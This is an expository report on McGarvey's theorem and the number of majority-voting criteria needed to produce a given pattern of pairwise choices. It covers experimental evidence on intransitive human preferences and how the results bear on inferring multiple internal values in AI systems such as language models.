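# McGarvey's theorem and what preference cycles reveal about the number and weights of an agent's internal criteria

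## The question and the terms it needs

McGarvey's theorem is a result in voting theory about committees that compare options two at a time and decide each comparison by majority vote. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that a large enough committee can produce any pattern of pairwise decisions. That includes circular patterns, in which the committee picks A over B, B over C and C over A, even though every member ranks the options consistently.

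A single agent's choices can form cycles too. Suppose an observer sees only which item the agent picks from each pair of items on a list, and finds cycles. One explanation is that the agent has several internal standards, each consistent on its own, which combine the way a committee's votes do. The observer would then like to know how many standards the agent has and how much each counts.

Economists applied the idea to individuals almost at once. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory, which places each option on one scale, fails to describe many people's economic preferences even approximately. May reasoned that experimenters had already observed circular preferences, and that preferences based on many criteria can be expected to be circular.

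### Where the question arises in AI alignment

People who try to align AI systems with human intentions need some account of what a trained system values. The simplest is that the system gives every option a fixed score on a single scale and always chooses the option with the higher score. If such a system chose A over B and B over C, it would also choose A over C, so this account can't explain a preference cycle, in which the system chooses C over A.

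Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight language model. They asked it about a runaway car that must hit one of two people. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. They propose that such cycles come from several orderings, each free of cycles, and they warn that anyone who fits a single ranking to the choices risks averaging those orderings away. They also say in a footnote that they mean this only "as if": the choices look like the product of several orderings, and they make no claim about the mechanism inside the model. (Cycles do become rarer in more capable models, according to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which reports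 a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle across 20 models on one set of questions.)

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, first as a theory of human values, does make a claim about what is inside an agent. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", called shards, which past rewards have built up. For example, someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding becomes a little more disposed to do whatever led to it. Later research applies the same idea to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. An agent made of many such parts might well choose inconsistently, so people have suggested cyclic choices as a sign that the parts exist.

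Shard theory doesn't imply a committee with equal votes, though. It leaves open how much weight each shard has and how the shards' influences combine into one action. A shard need not rank all the options, and it may be inactive in most situations. The most important difference from a committee is that shards are "contextually activated". *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) tested a network trained to find cheese in mazes. In 5,000 new mazes, the network had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the place where the cheese used to be during training. A statistical model given a few facts about each maze, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". That is fairly good evidence that the strength of each goal's influence varies with the maze's layout, unlike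 a vote of fixed size.

This difference determines whether an agent's choices can show how many parts it has. If one part ranks the options in any order and another ranks them in exactly the reverse order, then for every pair, one of the two ranks the agent's choice higher. If the situation can determine which part prevails, these two parts can account for every possible set of choices, so no cycle is evidence for a third.

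Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, separates the two cases when discussing what makes one outcome better than another. A cycle can arise because an option's value changes with what it is compared to. It can also arise when values stay fixed, if they have several dimensions and are combined by a rule other than addition. McGarvey's theorem belongs to the second case. Applying it to an agent made of shards requires assumptions that Pope and Turner did not make: each shard ranks all the options, its ranking stays the same from one comparison to the next, and each shard has one equal vote. Muñoz uses majority rule to illustrate the second case but does not find it a plausible principle of value, because it ignores how much better one option is than another. An option that is slightly better in two respects and vastly worse in a third still wins. This report starts with majority rule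 mostly because mathematicians have worked out in detail what it can and cannot produce. Other rules can give different counts of criteria for the same choices.

### The definitions, with a four-option example

An *option* is one of the things the agent chooses between. A *criterion* is an internal evaluator that ranks all the options from best to worst, without ties. A *combination rule* turns the criteria's rankings into one choice for each pair of options. Unless stated otherwise, the rule is *simple majority*, under which the agent chooses whichever option more than half of the criteria rank higher.

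Take four options, A, B, C and D, and three criteria that rank them as follows, best first.

- Criterion 1: A, B, C, D
- Criterion 2: B, C, D, A
- Criterion 3: D, A, B, C

Four options make six pairs. The table shows which option each criterion favours in each pair, and what the majority does.

| Pair | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Arc | Support | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
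| A and B | A | B | A | A → B | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | A | C | A | A → C | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | A | D | D | D → A | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | B | B | B | B → C | 3 | 3 |
| B and D | B | B | D | B → D | 2 | 1 |
| C and D | C | C | D | C → D | 2 | 1 |

Each entry in the "Arc" column is an *arc*, where A → B means that the agent chooses A over B. The six arcs together form a *tournament*, a complete record of which option the agent chooses from each pair, with no ties. The *support* of an arc is the number of criteria that agree with it. Its *margin* is the number that agree minus the number that disagree, so with k criteria the margin is twice the support minus k. The observer sees only the "Arc" column.

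A *cycle* is a sequence of options in which the agent chooses each over the next and the last over the first. This tournament has three: A → B → D → A, A → C → D → A, and A → B → C → D → A. Any tournament with a cycle of four or more options also has a three-option cycle. If the agent chooses the third option in the longer cycle over the first, the first three options form a cycle. If it chooses the first over the third, removing the second leaves a shorter cycle, and the same step can be repeated until a three-option cycle appears. An observer can therefore find out whether a tournament has any cycles by checking only the triples. If no triple forms a cycle, the tournament is a ranking, and one criterion explains it.

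A tournament is *producible by k criteria* if some k equally weighted rankings yield it by simple majority. Its *McGarvey number* is the smallest such k. The example's McGarvey number is 3. One criterion cannot produce a cycle. Two criteria tie on any pair where they disagree, so they produce a tournament only if they are the same ranking, and then they cannot produce a cycle either. The table shows that three criteria are enough.

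### Why the McGarvey number is always odd

The smallest number of criteria that can produce a given tournament is always odd, which is why the example went from one to three. Suppose an even number of criteria, say six, produces a tournament. A tournament has no ties, so no pair splits three against three, and at least four criteria support each arc. If we remove any one criterion, the closest possible split is three against two, which is still a majority in the same direction. The remaining five criteria therefore produce the same tournament, so six was not the smallest number.

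The argument works for every even number m. Each arc has a support of at least m/2 + 1, so removing one criterion leaves at least m/2, which is more than half of the remaining m − 1. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) prove this in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*. They also show that if the agent is indifferent between two options and the criteria have to reproduce that tie exactly, the smallest number of criteria is always even, because an odd number cannot split equally.

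The minimum number of criteria that can produce a given tournament must be odd, but an agent may have an even number. For example, two copies of each of the three rankings above make six criteria, which produce the same tournament with supports of four and six.

### Different names and a trap in the notation

The mathematical literature is about elections and graphs, and its vocabulary differs from the one used here.

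| Term here | Usual names in the literature |
| --- | --- |
| option | alternative, candidate, vertex |
| criterion | voter, linear order |
| list of all the criteria's rankings | preference profile |
| producible by k criteria | k-inducible |
| McGarvey number | majority dimension |

The phrase "k-majority tournament" has two meanings, as Bachmeier and colleagues point out. In 2006, Alon and co-authors used it for a tournament made by 2k − 1 rankings, because a majority of 2k − 1 voters has at least k members. In 2009, Kierstead and co-authors used it for a tournament made by k rankings, and Bachmeier and colleagues follow them. A "3-majority tournament" therefore comes from five rankings in the first convention and three in the second. Confusing the two conventions makes the number of criteria wrong by almost a factor of two.

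A smaller source of confusion is that papers record the point at which k criteria stop being enough in different ways. Bachmeier and colleagues give the largest number of options at which k criteria can still produce every tournament. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, give the smallest number at which k criteria cannot produce every tournament, which is one higher. They write m for the number of voters in that paper and k in its companion, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026).

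### The fewest criteria, the actual number and the weights

"How many criteria does this agent have?" runs together two questions, and the weights raise another.

The smallest number of criteria that could produce the tournament depends only on the arcs and the combination rule. Given enough time, a computer can find it without any other information about the agent. Under simple majority, this minimum is the McGarvey number.

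The agent has at least as many criteria as the McGarvey number if the assumptions hold, but the tournament sets no upper limit. If we add any fourth ranking to the three above, and its exact reverse as a fifth, the two cancel on every pair, so every margin and every arc stays the same. We can keep adding such pairs without the observer seeing any difference, so an agent with three criteria and an agent with 303 can leave identical records.

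Even an observer who knew that there were exactly three criteria could not work out their rankings from the tournament. If criterion 1 ranked the options A, C, B, D instead of A, B, C, D, only the support for B over C would change. It would fall from three criteria to two, which is still a majority, so the tournament would be the same.

Similarly, a tournament can rule out some weights while leaving a wide range of others open. Suppose the three criteria carry 40, 35 and 25 percent of the total weight, and the agent chooses whichever option has more than half the weight behind it. Any two criteria still outweigh the third, so all six arcs stay as they were. If the first criterion carries 60 percent instead, it decides every pair alone, so the cycles disappear and the tournament matches criterion 1's ranking.

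The number of criteria and their weights are also hard to separate. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan distinguish the voters in a profile from the different rankings those voters hold, since several voters may share a ranking. Inside an agent, two criteria with the same ranking and one vote each have the same effect on choices as a single criterion with two votes. An observer therefore can't tell these cases apart from any number of pairwise choices, though inspecting the agent's machinery might give a reason to count two criteria.

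## One cycle among three options

The smallest cycle has three options, and three rankings are enough to produce it. The French mathematician Condorcet published the standard example in 1785.

- Criterion 1: A, B, C
- Criterion 2: B, C, A
- Criterion 3: C, A, B

Criteria 1 and 3 put A above B, criteria 1 and 2 put B above C, and criteria 2 and 3 put C above A. Majority rule therefore produces the cycle A → B → C → A, where each arc has a support of two and a margin of one. Each criterion is outvoted on exactly one pair, and that pair is different for each criterion.

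Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* applies Condorcet's voter rankings to one person comparing three universities. University A is best for research, B for teaching and C for influence outside academia, and the second and third places follow the lists above. Someone who thinks these criteria matter about equally, and who prefers whichever university is better on most of them, will have circular preferences.

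### Why two criteria are too few

Two criteria can't produce a majority cycle, whatever their weights. If one is heavier, it has more than half of the total weight, so the agent's choices follow its ranking on every pair. Two equally weighted criteria can't produce a cycle either, because they tie on every pair where they disagree.

Two criteria can't produce a cycle even if they rate some options as equal. If one criterion is heavier, it decides every pair except its ties, and the lighter one breaks those, which gives a consistent order. If the weights are equal, the agent chooses A over B only if neither criterion rates B higher and at least one rates A higher. From each option in a cycle to the one it beats, neither criterion's rating could rise, and at least one would fall. A criterion whose rating fell would have to rate the starting option lower than itself, which is impossible.

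If the agent combines its criteria by majority, a single cycle therefore proves that it has at least three. Some other rules can produce cycles from only two criteria.

The cycle also shows that the agent's criteria include all three of Condorcet's rankings, possibly among others. More than half of the weight supports C → A, and more than half supports A → B. Two majorities always overlap, so at least one criterion supports both arcs and therefore ranks the options C, A, B. The same argument applied to the other two pairs of arcs gives A, B, C and B, C, A.

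If the agent has exactly three criteria, the cycle determines their rankings of these three options. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan prove this for three voters by a counting argument. Each voter disagrees with exactly one arc of the cycle, and no two voters disagree with the same arc. In the earlier four-option example, criterion 1 could swap B and C without changing the tournament only because the arc between B and C is not part of any three-option cycle.

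All that the cycle reveals about the weights of three criteria is that each has less than half of the total.

### No ranking agrees with all three arcs

There are only six ways to rank three options, so it is easy to check how much of the cycle each one agrees with.

| Ranking | A → B | B → C | C → A | Arcs it agrees with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes | 2 |
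| C, A, B | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| A, C, B | yes | no | no | 1 |
| B, A, C | no | yes | no | 1 |
| C, B, A | no | no | yes | 1 |

Every ranking agrees with one or two of the three arcs. A ranking that agreed with all three would put A above itself, and so would a ranking that agreed with none, because it would contain the cycle in reverse.

Each criterion adds its weight to the support for at most two of the three arcs. Measured as fractions of the total weight, the three supports therefore add up to at most 2, so the weakest is at most 2/3. Condorcet's rankings with equal weights reach that limit on every arc. An agent that chose one option over another only when at least 70% of the weight supported it could never have a three-option cycle.

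This limit applies to every tournament that contains a cycle, because a tournament with a cycle of any length also contains a three-option cycle. A tournament's *predictability* is the largest fraction such that some collection of weighted rankings supports every arc with at least that fraction. It is at most 2/3 if the tournament has a cycle, and 1 if it has none, since a single ranking then agrees with every arc. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan point out that no tournament has a predictability between 2/3 and 1.

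2/3 is also the lowest predictability that a tournament produced by three equally weighted criteria can have, because at least two of the three agree with each arc.

### Longer cycles do not need more criteria

The counting argument extends to a cycle of r options. No ranking can agree with all r arcs, so each criterion adds its weight to at most r − 1 of the supports. The supports therefore add up to at most r − 1, so the weakest is at most (r − 1)/r. Longer cycles therefore allow larger majorities, up to 3/4 on every arc for four options and 9/10 for ten.

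Even very large majorities can therefore form cycles. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who compares options on a dozen equally important dimensions and can't easily trade one off against another. They warn that the seemingly safe rule of choosing an option that is better on eleven of the twelve dimensions can produce a cycle once there are twelve options. This matches the bound, since (r − 1)/r equals 11/12 when r is 12.

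Such a cycle arises when the first dimension ranks the options in order from 1 to 12 and each later dimension has the previous ranking with its top option moved to the bottom. Option 1 then beats option 2 on eleven dimensions, option 2 beats option 3 on eleven, and so on to option 12, which beats option 1 on eleven. The eleven-out-of-twelve rule leaves most pairs undecided. An agent that settled those pairs by simple majority would also choose option 1 over 5, 5 over 9, and 9 over 1. Eight of the twelve dimensions, exactly 2/3, support each of these three choices.

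That cycle used twelve criteria because it needed large majorities. If bare majorities are enough, three criteria can produce a cycle through any number of options. Call the options x1 to xn, with n at least 3, and take these rankings:

- Criterion 1: x1, x2, …, xn
- Criterion 2: xn, x1, …, x(n−1)
- Criterion 3: x2, …, xn, x1

Criterion 1 ranks the options in order from x1 at the top to xn at the bottom. Criterion 2 uses the same order but with xn moved to the top, and criterion 3 uses it with x1 moved to the bottom. Among adjacent pairs, criterion 2 reverses only x(n−1) and xn, and criterion 3 reverses only x1 and x2, so every arc from x1 → x2 to x(n−1) → xn has a majority. Criteria 2 and 3 both rank xn above x1, which closes the cycle.

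With three options these are Condorcet's rankings, and with four they are the rankings in the earlier example. The majority agrees with criterion 1 on every pair except x1 and xn, so reversing the arc between those two would turn the tournament into a ranking. With 1,000 options, that means reversing one arc out of 499,500.

A 1,000-option cycle proves no more about the number of criteria than a three-option cycle does. To prove that there are more than three criteria, an observer needs a set of arcs that no three rankings can produce together.

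### May's experiment with marriage partners

May applied these ideas to individuals in a 1954 paper and tested them on 62 college students. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the experiment, which they call rather informal. The students made hypothetical choices among three possible spouses, whom May described as follows.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
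| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The rankings are A, B, C for intelligence; B, C, A for looks; and C, A, B for wealth. May had thus recreated Condorcet's example, using personal attributes in place of voters. A is more intelligent and richer than B, B is more intelligent and better-looking than C, and C is better-looking and richer than A.

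Of the 62 students, 17 made cyclic choices. All 17 chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the cycle that majority rule over the attributes produces. May took this as evidence that these students were following majority rule. If each of the 17 had been equally likely to cycle in either direction, the chance of all of them doing so in the same direction would have been 1 in 65,536.

May's design supplied the three criteria, so he did not infer their number from the cycle. An observer who saw only the cycle could have concluded that a student following majority rule had at least three criteria, but could not have named them or known whether the student was also considering something May had left out, such as how kind each candidate sounded.

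The other 45 students ranked the candidates without a cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that these students either treated one attribute as overriding or traded the attributes off against each other. Twenty-one of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent. They may have had the same three criteria as the students whose preferences cycled, but with more than half of the weight on intelligence. The absence of a cycle is therefore no evidence that a student had fewer criteria.

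### Were the cycles mistakes?

All 17 cycles went the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, explain how random mistakes can produce cycles in only one direction. Suppose a student really ranks the candidates A, B, C. A single mistake between A and C produces May's cycle, while the opposite cycle takes two mistakes, between A and B and between B and C. A group with many such students will produce May's cycle more often than the opposite one even if nobody has circular preferences.

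They illustrate this with 200 imaginary people, 46 of whom choose in a cycle, all in the same direction. The numbers fit perfectly if 23% of the people really have circular preferences and all three choices have the same error rate, but they fit equally well if nobody has such preferences and the error rates are 1%, 9% and 31%.

In May's experiment, many students ranked the options by intelligence, and a single mistake turns that ranking into the observed cycle. But such mistakes would have to be frequent. If all 17 cyclic students ranked by intelligence and slipped only on A and C, then 17 out of 38 such students slipped, or about 45%. Other rankings could account for some of the 17, so the real rate could be lower. Even so, this explanation would mean that many students found at least one of the choices very close.

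Earlier researchers had also doubted the strength of the result. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, lists May's experiment among several that found no significant violation of "weak stochastic transitivity". This condition, which allows for inconsistent choices, requires that anyone who chooses X over Y more than half the time, and Y over Z more than half the time, also chooses X over Z more than half the time. Tversky's own experiments did find violations, but Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reconsidered those data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence was still lacking.

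*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) uses Condorcet's rankings to show that Tversky's condition can fail even when a person has a consistent ranking at every moment. A person who holds each of the three rankings a third of the time chooses A over B, B over C and C over A each two-thirds of the time, which violates the condition. Switching among three rankings can therefore produce the same majority cycle as combining them by majority vote.

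Psychologists have a test that allows for this, called the triangle inequality. It requires the three choice frequencies around a cycle to add up to between 1 and 2, as the supports do. Mistakes can spoil this test too. Birnbaum gives the example of a person who always ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but errs 10% of the time on X and Y, 10% on Y and Z, and 30% on X and Z. This person chooses X over Y with frequency 0.9, Y over Z with frequency 0.9, and Z over X with frequency 0.3, which add up to 2.1, above the limit of 2.

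### Later tests of majority rule

A better way to separate mistakes from real preferences is to ask a person the same question more than once within a short time and see how often the answer changes. Birnbaum and Schmidt did this with 314 students in California and 103 in Germany, who chose between gambles instead of spouses. A randomly drawn ticket determined which column of this table paid out.

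| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $10 | $3 | $3 |
| B | $7.50 | $7.50 | $1 |
| C | $5 | $5 | $5 |

The columns rank the gambles A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, as in Condorcet's example. The criteria are now the possible outcomes of the draw, and their weights are the probabilities of those outcomes. Someone who chose from each pair the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Regret theory, which gives extra weight to large differences between prizes, predicts the opposite cycle.

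Each student made every choice twice. In California, 8% of students showed the regret-theory cycle on one set of choices and 7% on the other, but only 0.6% showed it on both. The researchers concluded that very few people repeated a cycle of any kind and that consistent rankings best described almost everyone. This counts against majority rule as a common way of choosing between gambles. The implications for choosing a spouse are less clear, because people can easily compare sums of money but have no obvious way to weigh looks against wealth.

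Some gambles do produce more cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed gambles to produce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. But when Birnbaum reanalysed their data to allow for mistakes, only about 11% of the preference patterns were the cycle that majority rule predicts, and about 18% were the opposite cycle.

Birnbaum then used four of their sets of lotteries to study individuals, presenting each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Of the 22 people whose answers were consistent enough to analyse, seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time. Four of those seven showed the opposite cycle to the one majority rule predicts. Only one person's choices fitted majority rule throughout, and that person showed the predicted cycle an estimated 95% of the time.

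On two of the four sets of lotteries, another participant chose almost exactly as a majority vote among three criteria would, following the predicted cycle on 110 out of 120 occasions. On the other two sets, the same person followed a consistent ranking on 113 out of 120. The outcomes rank the lotteries in the same way in all four sets, and only the sizes of the prizes differ. Majority rule ignores those sizes and would have produced the cycle in every set, so this person must have been using some other rule.

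## Any tournament can be produced by enough criteria

Three criteria can produce every tournament on three options, since each such tournament is either a ranking or a cycle. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that a simple majority over enough criteria can produce any tournament on any number of options. The proof shows how to construct each criterion's ranking.

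### McGarvey's construction

Pick one arc, u → v, and put the other options in any order, x1 to x(n−2), where n is the total number of options. Then add two criteria:

- u, v, x1, x2, …, x(n−2)
- x(n−2), …, x2, x1, u, v

Both criteria rank u above v, and they disagree about every other pair. The first ranks u and v above all the other options, while the second ranks them below and reverses the order of the others. The two criteria therefore add 2 to the margin of u → v and leave every other margin unchanged.

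Repeating this for every arc gives each one a margin of 2 from its own two criteria and nothing from the rest, so simple majority reproduces the whole tournament. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each uses two criteria, for a total of n(n − 1). *Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein) gives the proof in this form. The construction also covers ties, because a pair of options with no criteria of its own stays tied.

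The four-option tournament from the first section has the arcs A → B, A → C, B → C, B → D, C → D and D → A. McGarvey's recipe produces it from twelve criteria.

| Arc | First criterion | Second criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A → B | A, B, C, D | D, C, A, B |
| A → C | A, C, B, D | D, B, A, C |
| B → C | B, C, A, D | D, A, B, C |
| B → D | B, D, A, C | C, A, B, D |
| C → D | C, D, A, B | B, A, C, D |
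| D → A | D, A, B, C | C, B, D, A |

Both criteria in the first row rank A above B. In each of the other five rows, only one does. A therefore beats B seven to five, and every other arc has the same narrow majority. With 20 options, the construction needs 380 criteria, and every pairwise vote splits 191 to 189.

Twelve is far more than this tournament needs. The single ranking A, B, C, D already agrees with five of the six arcs, and only D → A is wrong. Adding the two criteria from the last row of the table turns D's one-vote loss to A into a one-vote win and changes nothing else. That leaves three criteria:

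- A, B, C, D
- D, A, B, C
- C, B, D, A

These are the three rankings that produced the tournament in the first section, except that one of them now puts C above B.

The shortcut works for any tournament. If a ranking disagrees with f of the arcs, that ranking plus two criteria for each of those arcs produces the tournament with 1 + 2f criteria and a margin of 1 on every arc. For any ranking, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of the arcs, so f never has to be more than n(n − 1)/4, which roughly halves McGarvey's total. More usefully, a tournament close to a ranking needs few criteria however many options it has, which is why three were enough for the 1,000-option cycle in the previous section.

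In *The maximum domination number of k-majority tournaments*, Ai and Yi (2026) build their tournaments in much the same way, using pairs of rankings that cancel except on chosen arcs and a final ranking that breaks the remaining ties.

### Why cycles never set an upper limit

A ranking and its exact reverse cancel, so any tournament that k criteria can produce can also be produced by k + 2, k + 4 and so on.

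Large enough even numbers of criteria also work. If k is the McGarvey number, using each ranking twice gives 2k criteria, and adding cancelling pairs gives 2k + 2, 2k + 4 and every larger even number. Since all odd numbers from k upwards already work, every whole number from 2k − 1 upwards is possible.

Some smaller even numbers of criteria may not work. Four equally weighted criteria can't produce a three-option cycle. Each arc would need the support of at least three criteria, so the cycle would need at least nine votes. But a ranking can match at most two of the cycle's three arcs, so four rankings supply at most eight votes. An observer who knows that an agent decides by simple majority and sees one three-option cycle can therefore rule out only one, two and four criteria. Seeing more cycles can raise the minimum number of criteria but can't set a maximum.

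If the number of criteria is unlimited, the hypothesis that an agent decides by majority among internal criteria fits every complete record of pairwise choices, so no such record can count against it. The hypothesis becomes testable only if it limits the number of criteria, for example to at most three.

Seeing the margins wouldn't help much either. Repeating the two criteria for an arc raises its margin by 2 each time, so any positive even margins on a tournament's arcs can be produced by some list of criteria. *Incoherent majorities* (Nehring and Pivato, 2010) proves a more general result, that majority voting over rankings can produce any given ratio among the majorities on different pairs.

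### Criteria that are not rankings

Nehring and Pivato's paper is about groups that vote on linked yes-or-no propositions. Choosing between options is the special case in which the propositions have the form "A is better than B" and every voter's answers fit a ranking. In this setting, McGarvey's theorem follows from two facts. The reverse of a ranking is also a ranking, and for any two options there are two rankings that differ only in how they order that pair, such as (u, v, rest) and (v, u, rest). McGarvey's two criteria for u → v are the first of these rankings and the reverse of the second.

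The theorem extends to some other kinds of judgement. If each voter sorts a set of objects into groups, majority votes on whether each pair belongs together can give any pattern of answers, including patterns that no sorting could match. The theorem fails for the propositions P, Q and "P and Q". Anyone who accepts "P and Q" must also accept P, so a majority can't accept "P and Q" while P lacks a majority.

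Larson, Matteo and Shelah (2018), in *Majority decisions when abstention is possible*, let voters abstain on some pairs and hold preferences that aren't rankings. They assume that if voters can hold one pattern of preferences, they can also hold the same pattern with the options rearranged in any way. One of their cases applies to an agent whose criteria each only divide the options into a better group and a worse group, without ranking options in the same group. Each option's score is then the number of criteria that put it in the better group, and A beats B exactly when A's score is higher. Majority choices based on these scores can't form a cycle. An agent whose majority choices do form a cycle must therefore have at least one criterion that does more than divide the options into two groups.

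Nearly every other kind of criterion can produce every pattern. The exception is a set of criteria under which each option beats exactly as many others as it loses to, which can produce only patterns in which every arc belongs to a cycle.

*Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) extends the theorem from simple majority to a broad class of other voting rules, with a condition on how much voting power each individual has.

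### Fewer criteria than McGarvey used

The number of criteria McGarvey's construction uses grows with the square of the number of options, n. In 1959 Richard Stearns gave a construction that needs only n + 2 criteria when n is even and n + 1 when n is odd. These figures allow for ties. A tournament has no ties, and the minimum number of criteria for one is always odd, so the figures drop to n + 1 and n. For 20 options, that means 21 criteria instead of 380.

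*A Note on the Voting Problem* (Fiol, 2012), whose result first appeared in 1992, lowers the number of criteria that is enough to produce any tournament a little further. The method builds the tournament two options at a time, adding two criteria with each pair.

Suppose that r criteria, with r odd, produce the tournament on the options so far, and that the next two options are a and b, with a → b. We put b at the top and a at the bottom in (r + 1)/2 of the rankings, and a at the top and b at the bottom in the rest. The old options keep their margins against each other. For now, b beats every other option by one vote and a loses to every other option by one vote.

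Some of those new arcs will be wrong, and two more criteria correct them. Sort the old options into four groups:

- P: options that should beat both a and b
- Q: options that should lose to a and beat b
- R: options that should lose to both
- S: options that should beat a and lose to b

The two extra criteria are P, a, Q, b, R, S and S, a, R, Q, P, b, where the second also reverses the order within each group. They cancel on every pair of old options. Both rank a above b, a above everything in Q and R, and everything in P and Q above b. Those are exactly the arcs that were wrong, and the two added votes turn each one-vote loss into a one-vote win.

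It helps to start from the largest group of options that contains no cycles, because a single criterion can rank the whole group. Any tournament contains a fairly large group of this kind. Some option always beats at least half of the others, so we can keep it, discard every option it doesn't beat, and repeat with those that remain. Starting from 20 options, the first choice leaves at least ten, the second at least five, the third at least two and the fourth at least one. The result is a chain of five options, each of which beats all the later ones. In general, a tournament with n options contains a chain of at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

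Adding the remaining options in pairs gives Fiol's bound. If h = ⌊log₂ n⌋, then n − h criteria are enough when one of n and h is odd and the other even, and n − h + 1 are enough otherwise. With 20 options, the chain of five leaves 15, which can't be divided into pairs. We therefore start with four of the five and add the other 16 options in eight pairs. The chain uses one criterion and each pair adds two, for a total of 17.

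Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan have checked by computer that five criteria can produce any tournament on 12 options. Starting from any 12 of the 20 options and adding the other eight by Fiol's method reduces the total to 13 criteria.

### Settling many arcs with two criteria

McGarvey's two criteria agree about only one pair of options. In *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings* (1964), Erdös and Moser use two criteria, which they call a couple, that agree about many more pairs.

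Suppose every option in one group beats every option in another. Two criteria both rank the winning group above the losing group, but the second reverses the first's order within each group. The two criteria agree that every winner is above every loser, and they cancel out within each group.

One couple can handle several such blocks at once, as long as no option belongs to more than one of them. The second criterion lists the blocks in the opposite order from the first, so the two criteria's preferences between options in different blocks cancel. An option outside all the blocks counts as a block of its own. With this method, three couples are enough for the four-option tournament.

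| Couple | Arcs it settles |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D and D, A, C, B | A → B, A → C |
| B, C, D, A and A, C, B, D | B → D, C → D |
| B, C, D, A and D, A, B, C | B → C, D → A |

The first couple uses one block, in which A beats B and C. The second couple also uses one block, in which B and C each beat D. The third has two blocks side by side, one in which B beats C and one in which D beats A. The three couples use six criteria instead of twelve, and every vote splits four to two.

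The saving grows with the number of options, because a large tournament must contain large blocks. With 1,024 options, an option beats about half of the others on average, so it beats every member of a random set of five about once in 32 times. On average, then, about 32 options beat every member of a set of five, and for at least one set the number is 32 or more. The arcs from 32 such options to the five they beat form a block of 160, and a single couple settles all of them.

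In general, a tournament on n options contains a set of about ½ log₂ n options that all lose to the same √n or so others. Roughly √n blocks of this kind fit side by side among the n options, so one pair of criteria can settle a number of arcs of order n log n. The tournament has about n²/2 arcs, which suggests that the number of pairs needed is of order n/log n. The blocks shrink as fewer arcs remain, but Erdös and Moser proved that this only multiplies the total by a constant.

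Erdös and Moser's proof has a huge constant, allowing for about 65,536 × n/log n couples, or twice as many criteria. It therefore improves on Fiol's bound only when log n is above about 131,000, and Fiol's bound is smaller for any list of options that an experimenter could use. Their proof does establish that the number of criteria needed per option falls towards zero as the number of options keeps increasing.

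### Counting how many criteria some tournaments need

A counting argument that goes back to Stearns shows that no fixed number of criteria is enough to produce every tournament.

Each pair of options can go either way, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) tournaments on n named options. A criterion is one of n! rankings, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, so there are (n!)^k lists of k criteria. Each list produces at most one tournament. If k criteria can produce every tournament, there must be at least as many lists as tournaments:

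(n!)^k ≥ 2^(n(n−1)/2)

Specifying a tournament on 20 options takes 190 bits, one for each pair. A ranking of 20 options takes about 61 bits, because 20! is about 2^61. Three rankings therefore carry about 183 bits, which is too few to produce every tournament. Some tournament on 20 options needs more than three criteria, and because the minimum is odd, it needs at least five.

Each missing bit halves the share of tournaments that three criteria can produce, so the shortfall of 6.8 bits limits the share to about one in 109. The lists also count most sets of three rankings six times, once for each order, though the order makes no difference. Counting each set once lowers the limit to about one in 650.

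If three criteria account for all of an agent's choices among 20 options, that is real evidence of structure, because three criteria can account for so few of the possible records of choices. If the agent seems to need five or more, that is weak evidence that it has many criteria, because an agent that flipped a coin once for each pair of options would almost certainly seem to need five or more too.

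Bachmeier and colleagues did a similar count for larger numbers of criteria. For each number of criteria, the table gives the number of options at which their count guarantees that some tournament cannot be produced.

| Criteria | Options | Pairs to compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 19 | 171 |
| 5 | 42 | 861 |
| 7 | 67 | 2,211 |
| 11 | 123 | 7,503 |
| 21 | 283 | 39,903 |

These figures are only upper limits. Some tournaments on eight options already require more than three criteria, and some on 22 options require more than five. The count proves that such tournaments exist but doesn't give an example.

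For large n, log₂(n!) is close to n log₂ n, so the inequality requires k to be at least about n/(2 log₂ n). In natural logarithms, this is (ln 2)/2 × n/ln n, or about 0.35 n/ln n. The approximation is too low for small n. With 20 options it gives 2.3, while the direct count gives 3.1.

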